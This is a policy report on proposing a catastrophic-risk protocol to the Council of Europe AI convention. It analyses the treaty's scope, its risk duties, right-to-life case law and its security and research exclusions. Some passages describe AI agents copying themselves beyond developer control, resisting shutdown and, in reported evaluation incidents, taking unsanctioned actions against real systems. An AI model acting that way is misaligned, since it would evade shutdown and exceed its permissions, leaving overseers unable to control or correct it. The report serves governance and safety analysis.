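# A catastrophic-risk protocol to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

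## What is the Council of Europe AI convention, and what would a protocol add?

The Council of Europe's framework convention on artificial intelligence (Council of Europe Treaty Series No. 225) is the first binding international treaty on AI. States that join it undertake to keep the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 but has not yet entered into force. According to the latest records, only the European Union has ratified it, in May 2026. States can add to the convention through an additional protocol, a separate treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. Such a protocol might deal with catastrophic risk from the most capable AI systems, including the risk that people lose control of them. Whether that could work depends on what the convention covers, who belongs to it, and how hard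 it is to add to.

### The organisation and its treaty

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, though people often confuse the two. Its members include all 27 EU countries, as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. A person who believes a member state has violated that convention can bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the state concerned.

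The Council of Europe cannot pass laws that apply directly to companies, the way the EU did with its AI Act of 2024. It drafts treaties, and a treaty binds a government only after that government has ratified it. The Committee of Ministers, which consists of the member states' governments, takes the organisation's decisions and adopts its treaties. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, gives opinions and makes recommendations. States that disagree about what the AI convention means must settle the matter by negotiation or some other peaceful means, and the human rights court has no special role.

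Work on the convention began in 2019 with an ad hoc committee, CAHAI, which spent two years examining whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain, according to the Council of Europe's *Former committees* page. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) then drafted the treaty. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Another 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. These figures come from the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a commentary published alongside the treaty that helps readers understand it but is not an authoritative interpretation.

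*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) is an account of the talks by an Icelandic member of parliament who followed them for PACE. The CAI met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024, but a drafting group open only to potential parties, and so closed to observers, met before the plenary sessions. That group settled some of the final compromises, particularly on the treaty's scope, at the end of the talks, and the full committee had no time for a meaningful debate on them. PACE then gave its opinion, as the procedure for Council of Europe treaties requires. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius that September.

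The convention has 36 articles in eight chapters. Chapter I sets out the purpose, the definition of an AI system and the scope, with exclusions for national security, defence and some research. Chapter II contains two general obligations, to keep AI activities consistent with human rights law and to protect democratic institutions and processes. Chapter III sets out principles of human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Chapter IV deals with remedies, so that people can learn when an AI system has significantly affected their rights, contest the result and complain to an authority. Chapter V is a single article on identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks. Chapter VI covers implementation, including public consultation and digital skills. Chapter VII creates a conference of the parties, where all the states bound by the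 treaty meet, and requires each state to report to it and set up domestic oversight. Chapter VIII contains the final clauses on signature, amendment, accession and withdrawal.

Most of these duties require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some end, so a government can satisfy many of them with laws it already has. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, the drafters wanted states to apply their existing human rights obligations to AI and did not intend to create new rights.

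### How a framework convention and a protocol fit together

That generality is deliberate. A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law or later instruments. Governments tend to choose this form when they agree that a problem needs a treaty but cannot yet agree on the specifics. The standard example is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed states to cooperate in protecting the ozone layer but contained few concrete obligations. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set limits on named chemicals, and countries had to join it separately.

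The AI convention allows for something similar. In its preamble, the signatories recognise that it "may be supplemented by further instruments to address specific issues" (Council of Europe, 2024). An amendment would be much harder to use for this purpose, because it takes effect only once every party has accepted it. Once the Committee of Ministers had adopted a protocol, willing states could go ahead with it while a reluctant party stayed out.

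It is less clear that anyone had catastrophic risk in mind. The CAI's mandate, which Ævarsdóttir quotes, provided for a general treaty plus additional instruments, binding or not, on the application of AI "in specific sectors". Catastrophic risk is not a sector in the way that health care or policing is, because it comes from what a model can do, wherever it is used. The preamble is the text that the governments adopted, and its phrase, "specific issues", is wider. The wording therefore leaves room for a protocol on catastrophic risk, but the drafting history gives it little support.

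A protocol could mainly add precision. Chapter V requires each party to have measures for managing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but gives it wide latitude in choosing them. A protocol could specify a class of models and what governments must require of the companies that build them. It could also designate a body to receive the results.

### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and loss of control

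Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but definitions vary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by an international group of experts for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines it by capability alone, with no fixed threshold, and includes the agents and robots that developers build on top of the models. California's 2025 law on frontier models instead applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), prefer the broader term "advanced AI", which also includes narrow systems such as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins. The choice of definition matters for a treaty because a biological design tool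 could be dangerous without being general-purpose.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to whole societies. For example, an AI model could give a small group with little training the help it needs to make and release a pathogen that starts a pandemic. In this case, the users intend the harm and the AI system does what they ask. Schwab and colleagues list help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that recent general-purpose models pose and narrow systems do not.

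Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) might copy itself onto computers its developer does not run and keep working after the developer has shut down the original. This could happen without anyone intending harm. The example is hypothetical, but developers and governments have begun to report related incidents, though these are far less serious than a system nobody can stop. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events across ten evaluation runs.

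The World Internet Conference group places loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities under "catastrophic and existential risks", and it judges that the triggers for this category remain insufficiently understood. It considers criminal misuse, damage to the information environment and failures of critical systems more pressing today. For catastrophic risks, it recommends precautions before deployment: tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds fixed in advance, and a working means of shutdown. Governments negotiating a protocol would be writing rules for harms that have not happened yet, and some governments would surely raise this point in the negotiations.

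### Why the idea arises

The convention is attractive because governments have already agreed on it as a binding treaty about AI. However, its published text contains no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act does, but it is the law of one bloc. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that none outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. Most of these models come from the United States and China, which the study excludes, but the risks extend to other countries.

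No international body has responsibility for catastrophic AI risk. The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023, and several governments have linked their AI safety institutes in a network to build a shared technical understanding of the risks. These arrangements produce evidence, discussion and guidance, but none can oblige a government to act on a dangerous model or a company to withhold one.

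A protocol would start with a treaty text, a secretariat, and a group of governments that have already negotiated about AI together. But it would also inherit the convention's weaknesses unless its drafters wrote it to avoid them. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, expects exemptions for national security and for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. These gaps matter for catastrophic risk because private companies build most frontier models. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own law before there is any international agreement on which AI capabilities to prohibit.

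### Has anyone proposed such a protocol?

No government or Council of Europe body seems to have proposed a protocol on catastrophic risk, and no research institute seems to have published a draft of one. Several texts come close to proposing one.

The closest official proposal is PACE's *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 24 June. It warned that new developments could produce a "super" AI that surpasses human abilities and escapes human control, with disastrous consequences. It called on states to consider "clear red lines" on certain technologies and a moratorium on developing super AI. It also urged states to ratify the convention, but did not suggest adding the red lines to it. For oversight, it asked all states to consider a new multilateral body for AI. PACE resolutions do not bind governments, and this one asked states only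 to consider these measures. Still, the committee's draft wording on red lines and a moratorium came through the plenary debate unchanged.

In the report behind the resolution, Bergamini, an Italian member of the Assembly, went a little further, writing that super AI might be impossible to control and that nuclear treaties could serve as a model for handling it (Bergamini, 2026). The report also cites a September 2025 campaign for an international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. The report does not propose a protocol, and none of the six other AI-related Assembly reports that Bergamini lists as under way is about one. They cover the future of work, the law of war, parliaments, the public sector, creativity and education, and gender equality.

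PACE has supported the general idea of adding to the convention. In the draft opinion of April 2024, Ævarsdóttir wrote that the convention would need more binding or non-binding instruments to cover specific sectors or develop some of its provisions, and that the Assembly was ready to help prepare them.

The natural expert body to receive a proposal is the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies, or CDNET, which succeeded the CAI in January 2026. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), CDNET looks after the convention until the conference of the parties exists, and it may propose new standards. Its work programme to the end of 2027 has eleven items, none of them a protocol. Seven concern HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. At CDNET's first meeting,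 in April 2026, members showed interest in quantum technologies, neurotechnology, online hate speech, AI companions and robotics, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), which does not mention catastrophic risk. The most likely opening in the programme is a report on the organisation's strategy for emerging technologies, due by the end of 2027.

A new Council of Europe instrument can begin with a feasibility study. In May 2026, according to Bergamini, ministers received a study of a possible legal instrument on foreign information manipulation. No comparable study exists for catastrophic AI risk.

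Proposals from outside the Council of Europe for treaties on extreme AI risk would create new agreements rather than add to its convention. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, outlines a treaty on loss of control in *New AI safety treaty paper out*. States would be responsible for enforcing it, including by pausing model development where necessary. The closest match in form to a catastrophic-risk protocol comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a new framework convention, separate from the Council of Europe's, with a protocol on global public safety and security risks. The protocol's obligations would rise in steps with the level of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international coordination, while higher-risk AI would need a licence under common safety standards. Only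 a joint international laboratory could develop and run very high-risk systems. Developing AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity would be prohibited until sufficient safety measures were in place.

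## Does the convention already cover catastrophic risk?

The convention covers catastrophic risk only in general terms. An AI disaster that killed thousands would harm human rights, so the convention's risk-management duties apply to it. But no article mentions catastrophe, loss of control or the most capable models, and each government largely decides for itself which measures are enough. Human rights law may impose a more demanding duty, because it requires states to protect people's lives from foreseeable dangers. The convention obliges its parties to keep AI consistent with that law, but courts have not yet decided what the law requires for catastrophic AI risk.

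### The aim of the convention

Article 1 of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) limits the treaty's aim to keeping activities in the lifecycle of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The explanatory report adds that the convention does not regulate AI technologies as such (paragraph 12) and creates no new human rights obligations (paragraph 13). A powerful or hard-to-control model therefore falls under the convention only if its development or use could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

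Catastrophic risk easily meets that test, since a pandemic started with an AI model's help would kill people. The word "lifecycle" is also broad. The drafters' examples range from planning and model building through testing and deployment to retirement, and they chose the term partly so that the convention could cover future risks. A dangerous frontier model therefore falls within the treaty's scope, subject to the exclusions in Article 3.

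Article 1 requires governments to grade their measures by the severity and probability of harm. For many AI systems, they can estimate both. For example, a government can count the errors in a system that awards welfare benefits and work out what they cost the claimants. Loss of control could cause extreme harm, but nobody can reliably estimate its probability, and Article 1 has no rule for weighing severity against probability. One government could therefore treat the risk as urgent while another dismissed it as remote, and both could plausibly claim to comply.

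The preamble is broader, encouraging governments to consider "the wider risks and impacts" of AI, including those to human health and the environment. This wording can help in interpreting the articles but creates no duty of its own. In the explanatory report, the negotiators cited the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 among their inspirations. Governments including the United States and China warned in that declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but the negotiators did not include that warning in the articles.

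### Reliability and human control

Article 12 requires each party to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems. These could include requirements for quality and security. The drafters understood reliability to include safety and robustness, and wanted developers to treat safety as a core requirement throughout a system's life. They also saw a role for assurance schemes (outside checks that a system meets a standard) in assessing open-ended risks that fixed rules do not cover well.

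A government could base safety standards for frontier models on Article 12, but the article does not require it to. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that states need only promote reliability, not ensure it. A state that supported voluntary technical standards could reasonably argue that it had complied. Reliability is also an awkward basis for rules on misuse, since a model that gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen is dangerous because it is reliable in the ordinary sense.

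Paragraph 103 of the explanatory report comes closest to a rule on loss of control. Under it, human oversight should guarantee, where appropriate, that an AI system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. The people overseeing the system should also have the competence, training and authority to oversee it. Frontier developers would recognise these as goals of their own safety work, but none can yet guarantee them for its most capable models.

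However, paragraph 103 is a comment on Article 15, which protects people when an AI system significantly affects their rights. The drafters had in mind systems that make or substantially inform decisions about people, such as a system that helps an official decide an asylum claim. An agent copying itself out of a company's computers is not making or informing such a decision. The explanatory report is also not binding, so a government could ignore the paragraph without breaching the treaty. A protocol could still include the paragraph's wording in a binding article that applies directly to frontier models.

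### Risk management and bans

Article 16 contains the convention's main duties on risk. It requires governments to maintain measures to prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, including monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, governments must also require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes.

The convention's explanatory report says that governments should consider how long a harm would last and whether anyone could reverse it, as well as its severity and probability (paragraph 108). A city that finds its housing software is unfair can switch the software off and compensate people, but it may be unable to correct the harm from a system that nobody can shut down. That is a reason to demand stronger evidence of safety beforehand. The report also suggests that testing may involve giving independent auditors access to parts of a system.

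A government could build a serious frontier safety regime from these elements, with tests before release, repeat tests after major changes and outside audits. But Article 16 also directs attention to a system's "context and intended use", which works well for a tool that screens job applicants but less well for a general-purpose model, because such a model has no single intended use and its developer does not intend it to resist shutdown or help with a weapon. Stoyanova also criticises Article 16 for switching between "risks", "adverse impacts" and "actual and potential impacts" without making clear how they relate.

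Under Article 16(4) of the convention, each party must assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure for "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes this assessment and decides against a ban has met the requirement. The explanatory report advises governments to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, to look at whether they can mitigate the risk in other ways, and to set up reviews so that they can lift a ban later.

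Another problem is that paragraph 4 of Article 16 refers to "uses", and training a model is not a use of it in the ordinary sense. Other parts of the article refer to "activities within the lifecycle", which include development, so the narrower word was probably deliberate. A government could argue that a company uses a model when it runs it internally, and this seems right. A government could also restrict development under its general duty to prevent risks, and Article 22 allows any party to give wider protection than the convention requires. Governments are therefore free to ban the development of a dangerous class of models, but the convention does not clearly require them even to consider a ban.

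The first draft of the convention, from June 2022, went further than the final text, according to Stoyanova's study of the published drafts. It set out levels of risk. Some unacceptable risks would have led to a full or partial ban if no other measure could mitigate them, and others would have led directly to a ban. The draft also gave national supervisors a procedure that could end in a ban. The negotiators had removed all of this by the next draft, in January 2023. They met in confidence, so the reasons are unknown.

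Stoyanova does not think that removing the risk levels necessarily weakened the duties. The EU's AI Act has such levels, but its exceptions are vague enough that a system used in asylum cases could escape the high-risk category. This is a fair criticism of sorting systems by their area of use, but it is less convincing for catastrophic risk, where the danger comes from what a model can do. A category based on dangerous capabilities would not depend on whether a model materially influenced an asylum decision.

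### How does HUDERIA treat catastrophic harm?

Article 16 does not prescribe a method for assessing risk, but the Council of Europe has developed one, HUDERIA. The committee that drafted the convention adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, the Committee of Ministers approved it in February 2025 and a set of practical tools, COBRA (Context-Based Risk Analysis), a year later. Governments and companies can both use them.

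The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that tracks AI policy, lists the main stages. Suppose a city wants to use an AI system to rank applications for social housing:

1. In preliminary scoping, the assessors would set out what the system does, where the city will use it and whom it could affect.
2. They would analyse risk factors, such as biased records or officials who accept the ranking without checking it.
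3. They would engage with stakeholders, including housing applicants and staff.
4. A detailed assessment would examine particular harms, such as families wrongly losing their place in the queue, and judge how severe and how likely they are.
5. The assessors would plan how to mitigate those harms.

They would then repeat the assessment as the system or its surroundings changed. In a draft of COBRA, the Council of Europe describes the early analysis as a way to find out whether a system is likely to pose significant risks. The results help determine how much further assessment and consultation would be proportionate.

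HUDERIA's criteria for harm include its scale, scope and probability. In human rights practice, scale means how grave the harm is, and scope means how many people it affects. A catastrophe would rate as high as possible on both. Its probability is hard to estimate because there is no record of past AI catastrophes. If assessors assign a very low probability, they could rank a small chance of mass death below a likely but modest harm. They could avoid this by deciding that some harms are severe enough to need strong precautions even when their probability is low or unknown.

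The starting point, COBRA, fits frontier models less well because it focuses mainly on the context in which someone deploys a system. People use a frontier model in thousands of contexts, and some of its dangers exist before anyone outside the company has used it. An assessor could adapt the method by treating the developer's own computers as the context and asking what the model could do there. That would require tests for dangerous capabilities, which are very different from an analysis of how software affects housing applicants.

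HUDERIA could not fill a gap in the treaty. It is not binding, and the Council of Europe states in the methodology that it is not meant as an aid to interpreting the convention. Parties can adapt it, use parts of it or choose another method. Stricter guidance on catastrophic harm would therefore help only if governments chose to follow it.

### Does the convention regulate general-purpose AI?

Schwab and colleagues examined whether the convention covers catastrophic risk as part of their August 2026 study of 20 jurisdictions. Five researchers collected laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in June and July 2026 and worked from the original texts. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The researchers looked for provisions on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and also recorded where they had confirmed that no such provision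 existed.

The study included documents that defined general-purpose AI (or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI) or addressed risks specific to it. Loss of control and significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons automatically counted as such risks. The convention was not among the 101 documents that qualified, because it defines AI in general terms, mentions neither risk and applies its risk management duties to AI systems at large. Eight of the jurisdictions in the study had negotiated or signed the convention, but Schwab and colleagues conclude that this gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose AI.

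This reading of the text is convincing, but "aimed at" is an important qualification. A general duty to manage AI risks still applies to general-purpose models, much as a general duty to keep a workplace safe applies to a new kind of machine. The study also leaves out court judgments, so it cannot show whether human rights law already requires more. Its wider results suggest the convention is fairly typical. Across the 20 jurisdictions, prohibitions address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

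### The argument from the right to life

Article 4 of the convention requires each party to keep AI activities consistent with its existing obligations to protect human rights. For Council of Europe members, these include the obligation to protect the right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Other countries may have similar obligations under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty.

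*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. The right to life forbids governments to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from threats to life. Those threats include disease and natural disasters, so the duty should also cover an AI system that nobody controls. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, but it requires states to regulate companies whose work endangers people.

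The hardest part of the argument is showing that the duty applies when experts disagree about how likely the danger is. Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is not a good reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. They see this principle in several human rights decisions, including European Court of Human Rights judgments on industrial and natural hazards.

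*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a 1993 methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, after which waste engulfed nearby homes and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life because the authorities knew of the danger and failed to take the necessary measures. It held that states must have laws and administrative systems that deter threats to life, especially from dangerous industrial activities.

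The court applied similar reasoning to a natural hazard in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008). Mudslides damaged the town of Tyrnauz's defences in 1999, and the authorities had not repaired them or adequately warned residents when more slides struck in 2000. The court found a violation of the right to life. In *Kolyadenko v. Russia* (2012), the operators of a reservoir near Vladivostok released water during heavy rain and flooded homes downstream. The applicants survived, but the court still found a violation because the authorities had known about the risk and failed to protect people living below the reservoir. So the duty to protect life can apply even when the applicant has not lost anyone.

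These cases support a good part of the argument. Druzin and colleagues derive from them a duty to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, which would also be a sensible outline for frontier AI. But the hazards in these cases were local and fairly well understood. The authorities in Istanbul had an expert report about a particular rubbish tip, and engineers knew that methane could explode. No government has equivalent evidence about when an AI system might escape human control.

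The court's 2024 climate judgment, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, is closer in scale. An association of older Swiss women and four individuals complained that Switzerland's inadequate response to climate change was affecting their lives and living conditions, according to FTB Chambers' *Positive Obligations, Standing, and Victim Status in Klimaseniorinnen v Switzerland*. The court found violations of Article 8, the right to private and family life, and of the right of access to a court. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* describes the judgment as the first in which an international court ruled against a state on human rights grounds for insufficient climate action.

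According to Columbia Law School's *Historic and Unprecedented* (2024), the court held that states have a duty to adopt measures to mitigate climate change, and that Switzerland had exceeded its discretion by missing its past emissions targets. The judgment helps the argument about AI because the court accepted a duty to act on a global danger with many contributors. However, it decided the case under Article 8 and did not rule on whether Switzerland had violated the right to life.

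### How far do the objections hold?

One objection is that nobody could prove that a government's inaction caused a catastrophe, least of all before it happened. Stoyanova explains that whether a state has breached its duty to protect depends not only on harm but also on causation, on what the state knew or should have known, and on whether it could reasonably have been expected to act.

The objection about causation is weaker than it looks. In the climate case, it was enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. The court did not require proof that the harm would have been avoided if Switzerland had acted. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which followed a cyanide spill at a gold mine, the applicants could not prove that pollution had worsened a child's asthma, but the court still found a violation of Article 8 because Romania had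 failed to assess the risks properly and protect the people living nearby. A country that hosts a frontier developer probably could not use causation to defend doing nothing. A small country with no developer would have a better defence, since few measures it could take alone would change what happens.

What governments know is harder to establish. The climate judges could rely on decades of scientific assessments, while experts still disagree sharply about catastrophic AI risk. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing a 2019 commentary by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the 1966 covenant. The committee asks states to address "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody has died. But it endorsed a precautionary approach only when discussing the environment, so applying that approach to AI relies on an analogy.

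One of their examples, *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), also has a limit. The committee considered the danger that rising seas posed to Torres Strait islanders over the next 10 to 15 years and found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life. The International Court of Justice was also cautious in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the Uruguay River, holding that precaution may be relevant to interpreting a treaty but does not shift the burden of proof. Still, the objection from uncertainty is weakening, because a government institute and developers have now reported AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems. A government would struggle to argue that it was unaware of the problem.

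The duty to protect life can apply even when the victims of a future catastrophe are unidentified, because in the cases about dangerous activities it covered everyone living near the hazard. Critics can object by citing *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher who had become fixated on a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The court asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual, and found no violation of the right to life. Few claims about catastrophic AI risk could meet that test, but *Osman* was about protecting particular people from a criminal.

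Disagreement about the danger makes the duty harder to enforce. In the climate case, the court rejected the four women's individual complaints because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. It allowed the association to sue under special criteria for climate cases. A group worried about AI would have to persuade the court to create a similar exception, and it seems unlikely to succeed while the danger remains disputed.

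Jurisdiction is a more serious obstacle. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states owe duties mainly to people on their own territory. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the court rejected a complaint by six young people from Portugal against Portugal and 32 other states. It refused to hold the other states responsible just because their emissions affected people in Portugal. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took the broader view, in a 2017 advisory opinion that Druzin and colleagues cite, that a state can be responsible for significant environmental damage abroad from activities that began on its territory.

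Under the European approach, a person in France could complain that France had failed to protect them, but could not bring a case in the Strasbourg court against the United States or China, where companies build most frontier models. The UK is a partial exception, because it is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights and Google DeepMind is based in London. For most members, the duty would cover what they can do at home, such as controlling which models companies sell there and preparing for emergencies.

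The strongest objection is that states have wide discretion over how to protect life. In *Budayeva*, the court said that it must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. A government could also point to the benefits of AI. Druzin and colleagues discuss the legal scholar John McGinnis's argument that regulating for existential risk would sacrifice definite benefits to prevent speculative harms. They reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle who accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein supports precautions but favours the least costly ones that work, and governments could reasonably disagree about which those are.

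Even in the climate case, the judges left Switzerland considerable freedom to choose its policies. They could identify a failure because they had emissions targets to measure against. There is no equivalent for catastrophic AI risk. A court might find that a government had violated human rights by doing nothing, but it would have little basis for deciding which models need testing, how much risk is acceptable or when a developer must stop. Druzin and colleagues also leave the form of regulation open.

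A protocol could supply some of those answers. It might also influence the Strasbourg court, which often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. As of 2025, according to Stoyanova, the court had not decided a case about harm from an AI system.

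## What do the security, defence and research exclusions leave out?

The exclusions leave out much of the work in which a dangerous AI system would probably first appear. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. The convention excludes national defence altogether, along with most research on systems not yet available for use. It probably covers a company's everyday internal use of a frontier model, but the text could be read otherwise. A protocol could cover research and security work if enough states wanted it to. Covering defence would be harder because the Council of Europe's founding treaty excludes defence from the organisation's remit.

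### The three rules

Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe convention, a party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A government can still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity and, according to paragraph 32 of the convention's explanatory report, applies regardless of who carries it out, so a company that runs a model for an intelligence service can also be exempt.

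National security activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. But governments can exempt them from the convention's own duties, such as assessing risks, keeping records and testing systems before their first use. These duties matter most for catastrophic risk because they apply before anything has gone wrong.

Paragraph 32 also limits the national security exclusion. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems, which have both security and other uses, as far as their intended purpose is unrelated to national security. Frontier models are dual-use, since the same model can analyse intercepted messages for an intelligence service and draft letters for an insurance company. A government would have to apply the convention to the insurer's use but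 not to the intelligence service's. This works for harms that come from a particular use, such as unfair treatment of the insurer's customers, but it works badly for a flaw in the model itself, because a model that resists shutdown may do so in both uses.

Article 3(4) is shorter and broader. It excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention without conditions and gives governments no option to include them. The drafters took the wording from Article 1(d) of the Statute of the Council of Europe, the 1949 treaty that founded the organisation. They added in paragraph 36 that other international law still applies to military AI. They gave no guidance on dual-use systems, but the same reasoning should apply, so an insurer's model should remain covered even if an army buys a copy.

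Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use". The exemption does not apply if "testing or similar activities" could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Nor does it affect the articles on safe innovation and on sharing information about risks, including risks that arise in research. Once a developer makes a system available, the convention in principle also applies to its design and development (paragraph 34). A government could then require the developer to show how it trained and tested the system, but too late to prevent any harm the system caused before release.

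### How the exclusions came about

The first draft had no exemption for security or research. In the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), the chair of the drafting committee proposed to exclude only systems used for national defence. A later article listed national security among the grounds for restricting certain rights, such as the right to have a person review an AI decision, but any restriction had to be necessary and proportionate. The draft expressly covered research and required it to be compatible with the core values of democratic societies. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), from January of that year, also excluded only defence.

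The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) introduced the research exemption and dropped the defence exclusion. States could limit the convention's principles for reasons of security or defence, but only in ways that their own law and international obligations already allowed. This was the strictest treatment of defence in any draft published by the end of 2023. The draft was a proposal by the chair and the secretariat that the committee had not yet discussed.

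By December, the defence exclusion had returned as a proposal, and the Council of Europe published four competing options on national security. One would have protected measures that a state itself "determines are necessary" for its security, as long as they respected international law. Another would have let states restrict the convention only where an activity was necessary to protect "essential" security interests. The final text takes the phrase "shall not be required" from the other two options but loosens the condition that follows. It drops the word "essential", and an activity need only be "related to" protecting national security.

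Governments have not published their reasons. Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the negotiating positions and learned in April 2025 that they were not open to the public. However, Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reported that the European Commission wanted to exclude systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, in line with existing EU law. The EU has a particular reason for this, because its treaties leave national security to its member states. The Council of Europe has no such limit, as a footnote in the PACE report on the draft points out. The Commission's position therefore does not show that the convention needed a security exemption.

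The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* offers the more general explanation that fewer states tend to ratify a human rights treaty when it is more rigid. That is plausible here, since the negotiators wanted to attract countries outside Europe. But the bargain is hard to judge because the states haven't said which of them would have refused to join without the exclusions.

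### What the critics wanted instead

In *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), CINGO, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, proposed two ways to account for national security without exempting it from the convention. The convention could leave out any reference to national security and let national courts weigh it against human rights, or it could allow restrictions on security grounds if they are set out in law, necessary and proportionate. The European Convention on Human Rights already takes the second approach with several rights.

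Supporters of the exemption could argue that human rights law already applies to intelligence services. CINGO has already responded that the European Convention on Human Rights would not bind countries such as the United States, Canada and Japan. This weakens the argument somewhat, although those countries are parties to the 1966 UN covenant on civil and political rights, which has similar conditions but no court to enforce them.

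Other groups made much the same case. A coalition letter published in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* urged negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for national security. Stop Killer Robots' *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* warned about the combined effect of the EU and Council of Europe exclusions for military and security systems. According to Ævarsdóttir, Amnesty International was unusual in also objecting to the research exemption. The critics were mostly worried about surveillance and abuse of power, so the debate paid little attention to the research exemption, the exclusion that matters most for unreleased frontier models.

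Ævarsdóttir pointed out that governments must report to the conference of the parties on how they deal with private companies, but not on their use of the security exemption. Other parties might never learn how often a government relied on it, or for what, which makes it easier to stretch the meaning of "security". SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* argues that, in periods of high tension, a nation can define almost anything as relevant to its security. A government that saw leadership in AI as a security interest could try to exempt a private company's whole frontier programme. Other parties would have a good answer in paragraph 32, because most of the company's customers would have civilian purposes, but they could contest the claim only if they knew about it.

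Ævarsdóttir's committee proposed deleting Article 3(4) and putting security and defence under one rule. That rule would have let a party restrict the convention where an activity was "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests" and complied with international law. PACE adopted its opinion on the draft in April 2024 by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention a month later with both exclusions.

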